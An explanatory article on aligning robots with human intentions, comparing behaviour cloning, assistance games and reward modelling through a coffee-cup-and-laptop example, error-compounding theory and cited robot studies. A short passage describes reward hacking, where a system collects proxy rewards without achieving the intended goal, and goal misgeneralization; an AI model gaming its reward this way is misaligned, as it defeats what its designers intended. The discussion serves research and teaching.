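# Aligning robots with human intentions: imitation, cooperation and reward modelling compared

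## What must a robot learn from people, and what can people give it?

A learning robot gets most of its behaviour from recordings of people doing a task, its own trial runs, and people's verdicts on those runs. A welding arm in a car plant repeats a path that an engineer has checked, but a robot that clears a kitchen has to choose a new path each time, among things its makers never saw, and the people who live there will like some of its choices and dislike others. Robot alignment is the problem of getting those choices to match what people intend. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) frames it as the question of whether the people concerned think a robot should do something, as opposed to whether it could.

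"Intend" covers more than the words of a command. In an example from the same paper, someone who tells a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but would hardly think to say so. Researchers have three main ways of conveying these unspoken wishes to a robot. In imitation, the robot copies an expert. In cooperation, it works with a person and tries to infer their goal. In reward modelling, it learns a scoring rule from people's judgements of its behaviour and then practises until it scores well.

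### The cup and the laptop

A robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee from one end of a table to the other, with an open laptop in between. Nobody has told it to keep the cup away from the laptop.

The example comes from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which tested it in simulation and on a physical arm with ten volunteers. In the simulation, the robot's objective at first counted only the length of the path, so the best route was a straight line, which took the cup over the laptop.

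Conventional robot safety does not help much here, because it mostly concerns collisions and there is nothing to hit in the air above a laptop. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* that it is fine for the same arm to carry a dry sponge over the same laptop. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that an empty cup is a different case again. The rule depends on what the arm holds and what lies beneath it, and a house contains many such pairs.

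Brunke and colleagues found these rules tedious to write by hand, so they had a language model write them. For the cup and the laptop, it produced three rules: do not pass above the laptop, take care near it, and keep the cup upright. A filter then altered any motor command that would break one of them. This works for hazards that the language model lists and places correctly. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots* describes 30 trials of a related system on a four-legged robot, in which the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from enforcing a correct boundary.

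### Policies, trajectories and rewards

The usual notation comes from reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets it out in full. At time t the world is in a state sₜ, which in the cup example includes the positions and speeds of the arm, the cup and everything on the table. The robot receives an observation oₜ, such as camera images and joint readings, which shows only part of that state. It then performs an action aₜ, perhaps a small turn of each joint.

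A **policy**, written π, is the rule that picks the next action from the observation. In current robots it is usually a neural network. Running the policy yields a **trajectory**, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …), the record of one attempt from start to finish. (On a real robot the record holds observations in place of the full states.)

A **reward function** r(s, a) gives a number to each action in each state, higher for better. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return:

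R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, except at γ = 1, where all rewards count equally. **Reinforcement learning** improves the policy through trial and error to raise the average return J(π) = E[R(τ)].

Losey and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the motion. If we leave out a term they add for the person's effort, the return is R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the trajectory τ and θ lists their weights. The robot has to estimate θ, which the person knows.

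An example with invented numbers shows why the estimate matters. The features are the length of the path and the distance travelled above the laptop, both in metres, and the weight on length is fixed at −1.

| Route | Length | Above laptop | Return if laptop weight is 0 | Return if laptop weight is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Short detour | 1.3 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
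| Long detour | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With a laptop weight of 0, the robot takes the straight line. With −2 it takes the short detour, as it would with any weight below −0.75. So the robot need not learn the person's exact weight, only one that ranks the available routes correctly. But a weight that works on one table can fail on another. If a pile of books blocks the short detour, a weight of −2 gives the straight line a score of −1.8 and the longer detour −2.0, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop again. Avoiding that takes a weight below −2.5.

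Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons not to have an engineer write the weights down. Success is hard to define formally, and a signal given only at the end ("the cup arrived") is often too sparse to learn from. Engineers therefore add rewards for things that usually accompany success, but the robot may then collect those rewards without succeeding, which is called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that reward hacking often consists of optimising the objective exactly as its designer specified it. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), in practice a designer writes a reward, trains the system, watches what it does and edits the reward by hand to remove the unwanted incentive.

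That procedure catches only the problems somebody notices. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a physical robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the robot's initial reward did not fully specify how to treat the cat, the standard baseline method asked a person ten questions and still gave its highest ranking to paths that took the knife substantially closer to the cat.

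### Could the owner simply say it?

Many recent general-purpose robots take instructions in ordinary language. Their policy is a **vision-language-action model** (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on robot recordings. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. Google's RT-2 outputs movements as tokens, the same kind of units it uses for words, while π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, connects the language part to a specialised network for actions. (The π in π0 is part of the model's name, not the symbol for a policy.) In both designs the policy now has two inputs, aₜ = π(oₜ, ℓ), where ℓ is the instruction.

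The owner may not be able to change the robot's path just by adding "go round the laptop" to ℓ. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, and tests whether current models use the second kind. Another AI model wrote a short correction for each of 390 simulated runs that three general-purpose VLAs had failed, and the VLAs tried again. The robots recovered 12.8% of the runs with the correction, 11.8% with a correction that gave the opposite advice, and 28.2% when they just tried again with a new random seed.

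The retry figure is slightly biased in favor of retrying, because the corrected runs kept the seed that had already failed. The near-tie between good and reversed advice is more informative. Bad corrections do not seem to explain that near-tie, since the researchers checked 50 by hand and found that 44 were based on the actual failure.

They suspect the problem lies in the training data, where one instruction typically covers a whole recording and doesn't describe the details of the motion. When they retrained models on descriptions of each segment, the robots moved in the direction named in a correction in about 84% of runs, compared with about 53% without the new descriptions and 50% expected by chance. Task success did not consistently improve. Language may therefore come to convey more of what people want than it does now, but the owner would still have to think of the laptop beforehand.

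### Five kinds of evidence

People can often convey by other means what they leave out of an instruction. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) illustrates three of these means with a robot arm that helps to assemble a chair. A person can give a demonstration by guiding the arm through the whole task, make a correction by pushing or twisting it to fix part of the motion, or express a preference by watching several attempts and ranking them.

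Demonstrations provide the most detail. They often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while cameras and joint sensors record everything. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that each demonstration ties up a robot and an operator, and that only a fraction of the recordings may prove useful. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, writes that a task usually requires hundreds of good demonstrations. For the cup, the owner would steer the arm around the laptop. The recording would show the detour but not the reason for it, so it would fit "keep liquids away from electronics" and "always bear left" equally well.

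People correct a robot when they see something going wrong, so the robot can learn from the correction what to avoid. The owner sees the cup heading for the laptop and pushes the arm aside. In the simulation by Losey and colleagues, the robot avoided the laptop unaided after four such pushes. But people's pushes are imprecise. A push meant to move the cup sideways may also tilt it, and the robot has to work out which change the person meant.

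Comparisons require much less of the owner, who watches two carries and picks the better one. This takes no skill at operating robots. But a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and Bıyık warns that a robot can need so many answers that the effort saved on each one is lost.

To give a rating, a person grades a single trajectory, for example as bad, good or very good. The drawback, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, is that the person has no second trajectory to compare it with and must apply the scale consistently from one day to the next.

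Success labels are simpler still, recording only whether the cup arrived. They can't distinguish the route over the laptop from the route around it, because both succeed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) documents the same gap in simulated tasks, where some successful runs include a spike of contact force or an object knocked out of place on the way. The label has to record what matters in the task, so someone has to know what that is.

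The three approaches would use this evidence differently. Imitation, in its plainest form (behaviour cloning), would train the policy to reproduce the owner's steering around the laptop. Cooperation, which theorists model as an assistance game, would treat the owner's push as a clue to how much the owner cares about avoiding the laptop, and might have the robot slow down or ask while that remained uncertain. Reward modelling would fit a reward function, called the reward model, that scores the owner's preferred carries above the others, and then use reinforcement learning to find the route. These pairings of evidence and approach are loose, since a demonstration or a correction can equally well be used to estimate a reward.

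### Unable, or skilled at the wrong thing

Suppose the coffee ends up on the keyboard. Perhaps the policy was steering around the laptop and the gripper slipped. Or perhaps it carried the cup smoothly over the laptop, as it would every time, and today somebody bumped the table. The robot lacked a skill in the one case. In the other it had the skill and a wrong aim. ("Aim" is shorthand for whatever the behaviour reliably brings about. Nobody has to suppose that the arm wants anything.)

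A robot's failure is misalignment in the strict sense only when the robot pursues the wrong aim. In the standard example, which uses a video game rather than a robot, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a character to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). When they moved the coin, the character still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must have been capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise the failure is one of capability.

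Some writers use "misalignment" more broadly. Sinha and colleagues apply it to a robot that tries to pick up a bag of chips and crushes them. Under the strict usage, whether this is misalignment depends on whether the robot could have gripped more gently.

Robots show both failures. Fang and colleagues ran several policies on 50 simulated tasks and recorded separately whether the gripper came near the right object and whether the robot finished the job. For a version of π0 with extra training on similar tasks, the gripper came near the right object in 84.5% of runs, but the robot finished the job in only 30.4%. The first measure is generous because a gripper can pass close to an object by accident, but most of the failures still look like a lack of skill.

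Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the reverse on physical robots. They asked for a different object from the one that usually went with the scene. One policy, π0.5, completed the task with the usual object in 74.2% of trials and with the requested object in 5.8%. For Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. These robots could plainly grasp and place things. A lack of training on the other objects does not seem to explain the failures, because in the simulated version of the test every object appeared in the training data, and still no policy completed the requested task more than 11.5% of the time.

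*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in ordinary use it is often hard to tell whether a robot lacks skill or has the wrong goal, partly because a wrong goal can itself lead to fumbling. A spilled cup looks the same in both cases. One can sometimes find out by changing the scene, for example by putting a tall box where the laptop was, so that the arm has to go around it to avoid a collision. If the arm does so without spilling, it already had the skill for the detour and lacked a reason to make it.

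More practice and better hardware help a robot that cannot make the detour, but they may do harm if the robot has the wrong aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if the reward a system plans with is biased, better predictions of what its actions will do can make it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a steadier arm would help the robot carry coffee over the laptop more reliably, when it actually needs evidence that the laptop matters, which only people can supply.

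## How does a robot learn by copying an expert, and why do its errors grow?

The most direct way to supply that evidence is to demonstrate the task and have the robot copy it, which is called behaviour cloning. ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built in the late 1980s, learned to steer a van this way from human driving. Pomerleau noticed that because a competent driver never strays far from the middle of the road, the network had no examples of how to get back from the edge. Much of the research on imitation since then has studied how much harm this gap in the training data does and how to close it.

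### Recording, training and running

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical modern setup, a two-armed robot called ALOHA that costs less than $20,000. To record a demonstration, a person moves two small "leader" arms through the task by hand, while two larger "follower" arms mirror the motion. Fifty times a second, a computer stores the images from four cameras and the joint positions of all the arms. The images and the follower positions make up the observation o, and the leader positions serve as the action a. The leader positions are needed because the follower positions alone would not capture force. When a follower presses on something, it lags behind its leader, and the size of that lag sets how hard the motors push.

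The demonstrations are now a long list of pairs (o, a), and the rest is ordinary supervised learning. In the simplest version, the training algorithm adjusts the policy π to make the average squared error small:

L(π) = E‖π(o) − a‖²

Nothing in this formula refers to the coffee, the laptop or any other goal.

When the robot runs, the policy turns the current observation into target joint positions, a fast low-level controller drives the motors towards them, and the cycle repeats. The training examples all came from the person's movements, but now the robot's own actions determine what its cameras see next. If the robot tilts the cup, it has to continue with a tilted cup, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next photograph it receives.

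### How small mistakes add up

Suppose the task takes T steps, and that in situations like the recorded ones the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. A wrong action takes the robot somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case the policy is useless there and the robot stays off course until the end. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over all the steps gives the average time off course, which for small εT is close to half of εT²:

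Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≈ εT²/2, summing from t = 1 to T

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the exact sum gives an average of about 19 steps off course. That average combines the 82% of runs in which nothing goes wrong with the 18% in which the robot is off course for an average of about 104 steps, roughly half the task. If the robot instead corrected every error immediately, it would be off course for an average of εT = 0.2 steps. The gap widens as the task gets longer, and at 400 steps the averages are about 70 and 0.4.

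This growth is **compounding error**. Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound on it in 2010. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let C(π) be the average total cost of a run, and let π* be the expert and π̂ the learned policy. Then

C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + T²ε

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this result and notes that the bound is tight, since on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. In the example, the bound allows an extra cost of 40 steps, and the robot that never recovers incurs about half of that.

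### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

In the example, halving the error rate roughly halves the 19 steps, while teaching the robot to recover at once cuts them more than ninetyfold. So examples of recovery are worth a lot, and an expert who does the task well hardly produces any. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm to collect them, called DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), which they presented in 2011. It works in rounds:

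1. The expert does the task, and the first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The robot runs the current policy. (In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't waste the run.)
3. For every state the robot reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. These new pairs join all the earlier ones, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

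At the end, one keeps whichever policy does best on validation. By then the training data include the states that the robot's own errors lead to, each with an expert's answer. For a suitable number of rounds N, the guarantee is

C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

The last term does not grow with T. ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs three steps to level a tilted cup, u is about 3. If the coffee has already spilled, u is as large as the number of steps left in the task, and the bound is no better than the one for plain copying.

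The proof also requires that the expert can answer for any state and that some policy in the chosen family fits all those answers well, since otherwise ε_N will be large. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited data in each round. Finally, the loss has to be strongly convex, which is possible for simple linear models but generally not for the weights of a deep network.

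Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it beat earlier methods, and on handwriting recognition. None of these tests used a robot. For robot arms, Zhao and colleagues object that step 3 is slow and unnatural with teleoperation, because the person has to work out how they would have moved the leader arms at a moment when they weren't moving them. In many current systems, the person takes over the controls instead, as a later section describes.

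### Predicting several actions at once

Zhao and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no extra work from the expert. Their policy, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), outputs the next k actions at once, as a chunk. In its basic form, the robot carries out the whole chunk before looking again, so a task of T steps involves T/k decisions. From 50 demonstrations per task, which took about ten minutes to record, ACT learned six delicate tasks on the physical robot, such as slotting in a battery, and succeeded 80–90% of the time.

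How much chunking helps depends on how much more often a chunk goes wrong than a single action. In the earlier example, the robot makes 20 decisions if it uses chunks of ten. If each decision still goes wrong with probability 0.001, the average time off course drops from 19 steps to about 2. But ten actions are harder to predict than one. If a chunk goes wrong ten times as often as a single action, the average is back at about 20 steps, and chunking has no benefit by this measure.

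Chunks also help when a person pauses halfway through a demonstration. A policy that uses only the current observation can't account for how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk long enough to cover the pause includes the moment when the person starts moving again. However, chunks make the robot react late, and its movement can be jerky where one chunk ends and the next begins. ACT therefore predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions.

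### Starting from noise

Squared error is known to work poorly when a task can be done well in more than one way. Suppose half the demonstrations move the cup around the left of the laptop and half around the right. Where the paths split, the action with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two, which moves the coffee over the keyboard.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by borrowing a method from image generators. During training, the computer adds random noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the observation. When the robot runs, the policy starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until a usable sequence is left. Different starting noise can lead to the left route or the right one, and the robot then follows that route for a whole chunk. On 15 tasks in simulation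 and on physical robots, the method beat earlier ones by 46.9% on average.

π0 uses a similar method called flow matching. It draws a straight line from a noise sample z to the recorded action a, picks a point sa + (1 − s)z on it, with s between 0 and 1, and trains the network to output the direction a − z. To produce an action, the policy starts from a new noise sample and follows the predicted direction in a few short steps.

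Both methods work well, but later experiments contradict the left-or-right explanation of why. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared plain regression with flow matching on 28 standard benchmarks, using the same modern networks for both. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which demanded high precision. They also made the flow policy average 64 of its own samples before acting, which should sharply reduce success if the samples were split between two routes. On the hardest task they tried this on, hanging up a tool, success went from 80% to 76%.

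Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to computing each action in several steps, with noise added during training and a training target at each step. A stripped-down policy with two such steps did about as well as flow matching. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also found few points in standard simulated benchmarks where demonstrations split between distinct actions, and found regression competitive on those benchmarks. But this finding is about the benchmarks, and demonstrations from twenty households might well include some people who go left and others who go right.

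### Must the error grow with the length of the task?

For more than a decade the T² bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions the length of the task drops out. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8B · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

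Here J is the average return, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and B is the most reward that one run can earn. If the only reward is 1 for delivering the cup, then B = 1 and T does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn up to 1, then B = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than growth in proportion to T².

The proof compares whole runs. The robot and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same on the robot's runs as on the expert's. Training on the expert's runs therefore reduces it directly. In the worked example, that chance rose from 18% for 200 steps to 33% for 400 because the example fixed the error rate per step. Under the theorem's conditions, the upper limit on that chance depends on n and |Π| and doesn't rise with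 the length of the task.

For this result to hold, the candidate policies must include the expert's own, the learner must use the same network at every step (otherwise log|Π| grows with T), and training must use the log loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidates, no method that queries the expert as DAgger does can improve on this result in general. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert stayed flat or shrank as the task got longer.

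Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that the argument does not apply to joint angles because it relies on the robot choosing exactly the expert's action. A program can do that with buttons on a game controller, but a policy that outputs an angle will almost always be off by some tiny amount. By the proof's measure, it then disagrees with the expert in every run, so the proof guarantees nothing.

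They go on to prove that things can be much worse than quadratic. In their worst case, the robot's error when it runs is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times its error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. For T = 200, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000. These are the differences between the two results:

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The policy can match the expert's choice exactly | Continuous, so it can only come close |
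| Measure of error | Any difference counts in full | Distance from the expert's action |
| Learned policy | Any family that contains the expert and shares one network across steps | Smooth, one action at a time, with any randomness the same in every state |
| Growth with T | None if the total reward has a fixed limit | Exponential in the worst case |

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the errors can grow exponentially. Suppose the policy adds an error of 0.001 millimetres at every step, and its reaction to being off course multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed factor each time. With a factor of 0.9, the deviation levels off at 0.01 millimetres, but with a factor of 1.05 it reaches about 35 centimetres after 200 steps. It is hard to tell from the expert's recordings which kind of reaction the policy has learned, because the expert was almost never off course.

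The robot's errors can grow even on a stable machine, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof constructs two such machines, each with an expert whose reactions work on that machine but would destabilise the other. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. Doing nothing would be safe on both but would imitate the expert poorly, while a smooth policy that imitates well becomes unstable on one of them.

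Simchowitz and colleagues describe several possible ways to avoid exponential error growth, two of which are already common practice. Their proof does not cover policies that act in chunks, or policies whose randomness varies with the state, as in diffusion. When they simulated their worst-case machine, plain regression drifted badly, diffusion did better, and diffusion with chunks did better still. A third way is to learn from an expert whose recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the machine itself is unstable, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

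Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a guarantee for action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before looking again. If disturbances die out by themselves and the chunks are long enough, the robot's error stays within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, for any task length T. Arms that receive target positions usually meet the first condition, because their low-level controllers keep pulling them towards the target. Chunking helps because the policy doesn't react to anything during a chunk, so it can't amplify a deviation, and the machine has time to settle. The robot has to carry out the chunk, so predicting ten actions and then looking again after the first one does not help.

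For machines that don't stabilize on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances during some of the demonstrations while recording the action the expert intended. The data then include recoveries, and nobody has to label the robot's mistakes afterwards. In two simulated running tasks, this did at least as well as DAgger. Zhao and colleagues had rejected the idea for ALOHA because a random jolt while someone is slotting in a battery can ruin the demonstration.

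An engineer can't use these results to predict how fast errors will grow on a particular robot. The exponential result describes a worst case, and errors did not grow on the simulated walker, which also has continuous actions. The theory does suggest that examples of recovery in the training data, and a machine that settles by itself, can matter more than a slightly smaller training error.

### Four policies, 12 to 200 demonstrations

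*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, October 2026) measured how a physical robot's performance changes with the number of demonstrations. The robot, a small SO-101 arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts, had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One operator recorded the demonstrations, and every policy trained on the same sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each set contained in the next. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, had already trained on recordings from other robots. The study scored 1,340 attempts, and the table gives the successes in its main comparison.

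| Policy | 12 demos | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5, whole action network retrained | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 20 |
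| π0.5, small add-on weights only | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, π0.5 did much better than ACT. With 100 or more, ACT did at least as well, but its lead is too small to be sure of, because testing the same trained policy twice on the same ten ball positions changed its score by two on average.

ACT's failures also changed in kind. With 12 demonstrations it usually closed the gripper beside the ball, with 25 or 50 it often reached the ball and then lost it, and with 100 it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts. (This count includes ten extra ball positions that the table leaves out.)

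The most common failure, which was unrelated to drift, was that the arm never really moved. This happened in 282 of the 1,340 attempts. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, and some policies apparently learned to stay still in the starting position. A robot that stays still keeps seeing that position, so it never starts. After Cowling cut the pause from the recordings, Diffusion Policy started in 90% of attempts, up from 4%. ACT and π0.5 never froze, although they trained on the same pauses, and the reason is only partly clear. ACT's chunks were longer than the typical pause, which may explain why it moved, but those of π0.5 were not.

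Copying the pause is an accurate imitation of the expert, so it scores well on ordinary accuracy checks. A follow-up paper, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), measured how closely each policy's actions matched 25 demonstrations that no policy had trained on. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the smallest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The comparison is a little unfair, because its error covered fewer steps into the future than ACT's did. But even among policies of one type trained on the same demonstrations, those with smaller errors didn't succeed more often. Pomerleau would have recognised the gap in this check. The arm always gets moving in a demonstration, so the test data contain no examples of a stuck arm.

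### What larger collections of demonstrations have changed

All 200 demonstrations in Cowling's study total less than an hour of recording. Companies and open-source communities now pretrain policies on far larger collections from many robots, and the clearest benefit is that a new task then requires little data. With twelve demonstrations, about three and a half minutes of data, the pretrained policy π0.5 got the ball between its fingers in 27 of 40 attempts, while ACT did so in 6 of 60.

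The larger collection did not raise the highest success rate in this test, but the training schedule may be the reason. With 200 demonstrations, π0.5 went through its data only about twice, in a run a fifth to a third as long as published ones, so Cowling does not conclude that it had reached its limit. The details of later training still mattered after pretraining. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts when only 0.07% of its weights could change, and in 130 of 200 when the whole action network could change, with the same data and number of training steps.

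Adding more demonstrations also reduces compounding error slowly. Suppose the error on the expert's data is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, which is one of the cases that Simchowitz and colleagues analyse. Offsetting a 17,000-fold growth in error would then take 17,000 times as many demonstrations. Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Cowling cites work by Lin and colleagues, who found that a policy's performance with new places and objects depends much more on how many different places and objects it trained on than on the number of demonstrations in each. For the coffee example, that would favour recordings from many tables, including some in which the cup starts to tip and the person saves it.

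## What does a copying robot learn that nobody meant to teach?

A robot can match its recordings almost perfectly and still learn the wrong rule. In Cowling's study, for example, an arm copied the pause at the start of its demonstrations and then never moved. This problem differs from compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the robot somewhere unfamiliar, because the policy may make hardly any mistakes on the recordings. It can arise because something irrelevant in the recordings always accompanies the right action, or because the demonstrators did things that nobody wants copied.

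### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A neural network learns to drive from video that shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light alone. A second network gets the same video with the dashboard covered, so it has to look for pedestrians. Both do well on the recordings, but the first drives badly on the road because it treats the light, which is a result of braking, as a reason to brake. This mistake is called **causal confusion**, and its telltale sign is that a policy with more information does worse.

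An accuracy check can miss this mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose the driver brakes once every 500 frames, for 50 frames at a time. A network that simply does whatever the light shows is wrong on the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it is right 99.6% of the time. A network that watches the road and misjudges one frame in a hundred is right only 99% of the time. But when the network that follows the light drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes.

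De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks rather than building the car. The tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot and playing three Atari games. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. One policy received the normal observations, and another also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies without this extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted demonstrations it had not trained on better than the other policy did, but played worse.

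They also reproduced Wang and colleagues' results in the driving game GTA V. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4 and needing 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3. The margins of error on the collision counts are wide, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

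More careful statistics on the same recordings would not necessarily help. In MountainCar, the two inputs that the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its actions, and the irrelevant input shared 0.65. Ranking the inputs by how well they predict the action would put the irrelevant one above a real cause. To tell causes from irrelevant inputs, somebody has to intervene, for example by switching the brake light on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes.

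The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed does something similar:

1. Train one network while blanking out random subsets of its inputs, and tell it each time which ones are missing. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the one network stands in for 2ⁿ policies.
2. Pick a subset, let the policy run with only those inputs, and record the total reward.
3. Estimate how much each input adds to the reward, favour the subsets that look best, and repeat.

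If there is no reward to measure, an expert can instead label the states on which the 2ⁿ policies disagree most. In MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version found the true causes within tens of runs. The expert version beat DAgger with far fewer questions. On the Atari games, only the reward version helped.

This earlier work used toy problems in which the researchers had planted the irrelevant input themselves. The method also assumes that each input stands for one thing, which is not true of a pixel, so for the games de Haan and colleagues first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot policy whose image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset. Its method, Causal-ACT, learns during training which inputs to keep. It did better than plain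 ACT, the chunking policy from the previous section, but the paper leaves real-world tasks to future work.

Another remedy is to choose the starting state of each demonstration, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. This requires neither a reward nor further questions to the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards an input the expert relied on, and they demonstrate it on two simple control systems. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where a person was looking.

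According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and none has been shown to work on another. The general alternative is to keep asking an expert, as DAgger does, but this is expensive. The same paper notes that one earlier work rejected the causal explanation and blamed the way a policy's actions feed back into what it sees. The dispute may not matter much to someone building a robot, since on either account the policy looks good on recordings and fails when it runs.

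### When the scene gives the answer away

Vision-language-action models can learn to ignore their instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives a short proof of why this costs them little in training. Let v be the images, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much information the instruction adds about the action once the policy has seen the images. The right side is how uncertain the instruction still is given those images. If every recording in one kitchen shows someone putting a cup in the sink, the right side is zero and the policy can predict the action just as well without the instruction. If 95% of the recordings show that task and 5% show another, the instruction adds at most 0.29 bits, compared with at most 1 bit if the two tasks were equally common.

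*LangForce* (2026) measured the effect by training a model without the instructions. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them. The small gap reflects the design of the test as much as the model's behaviour. If each scene reveals its task, a high score doesn't show whether a robot follows instructions.

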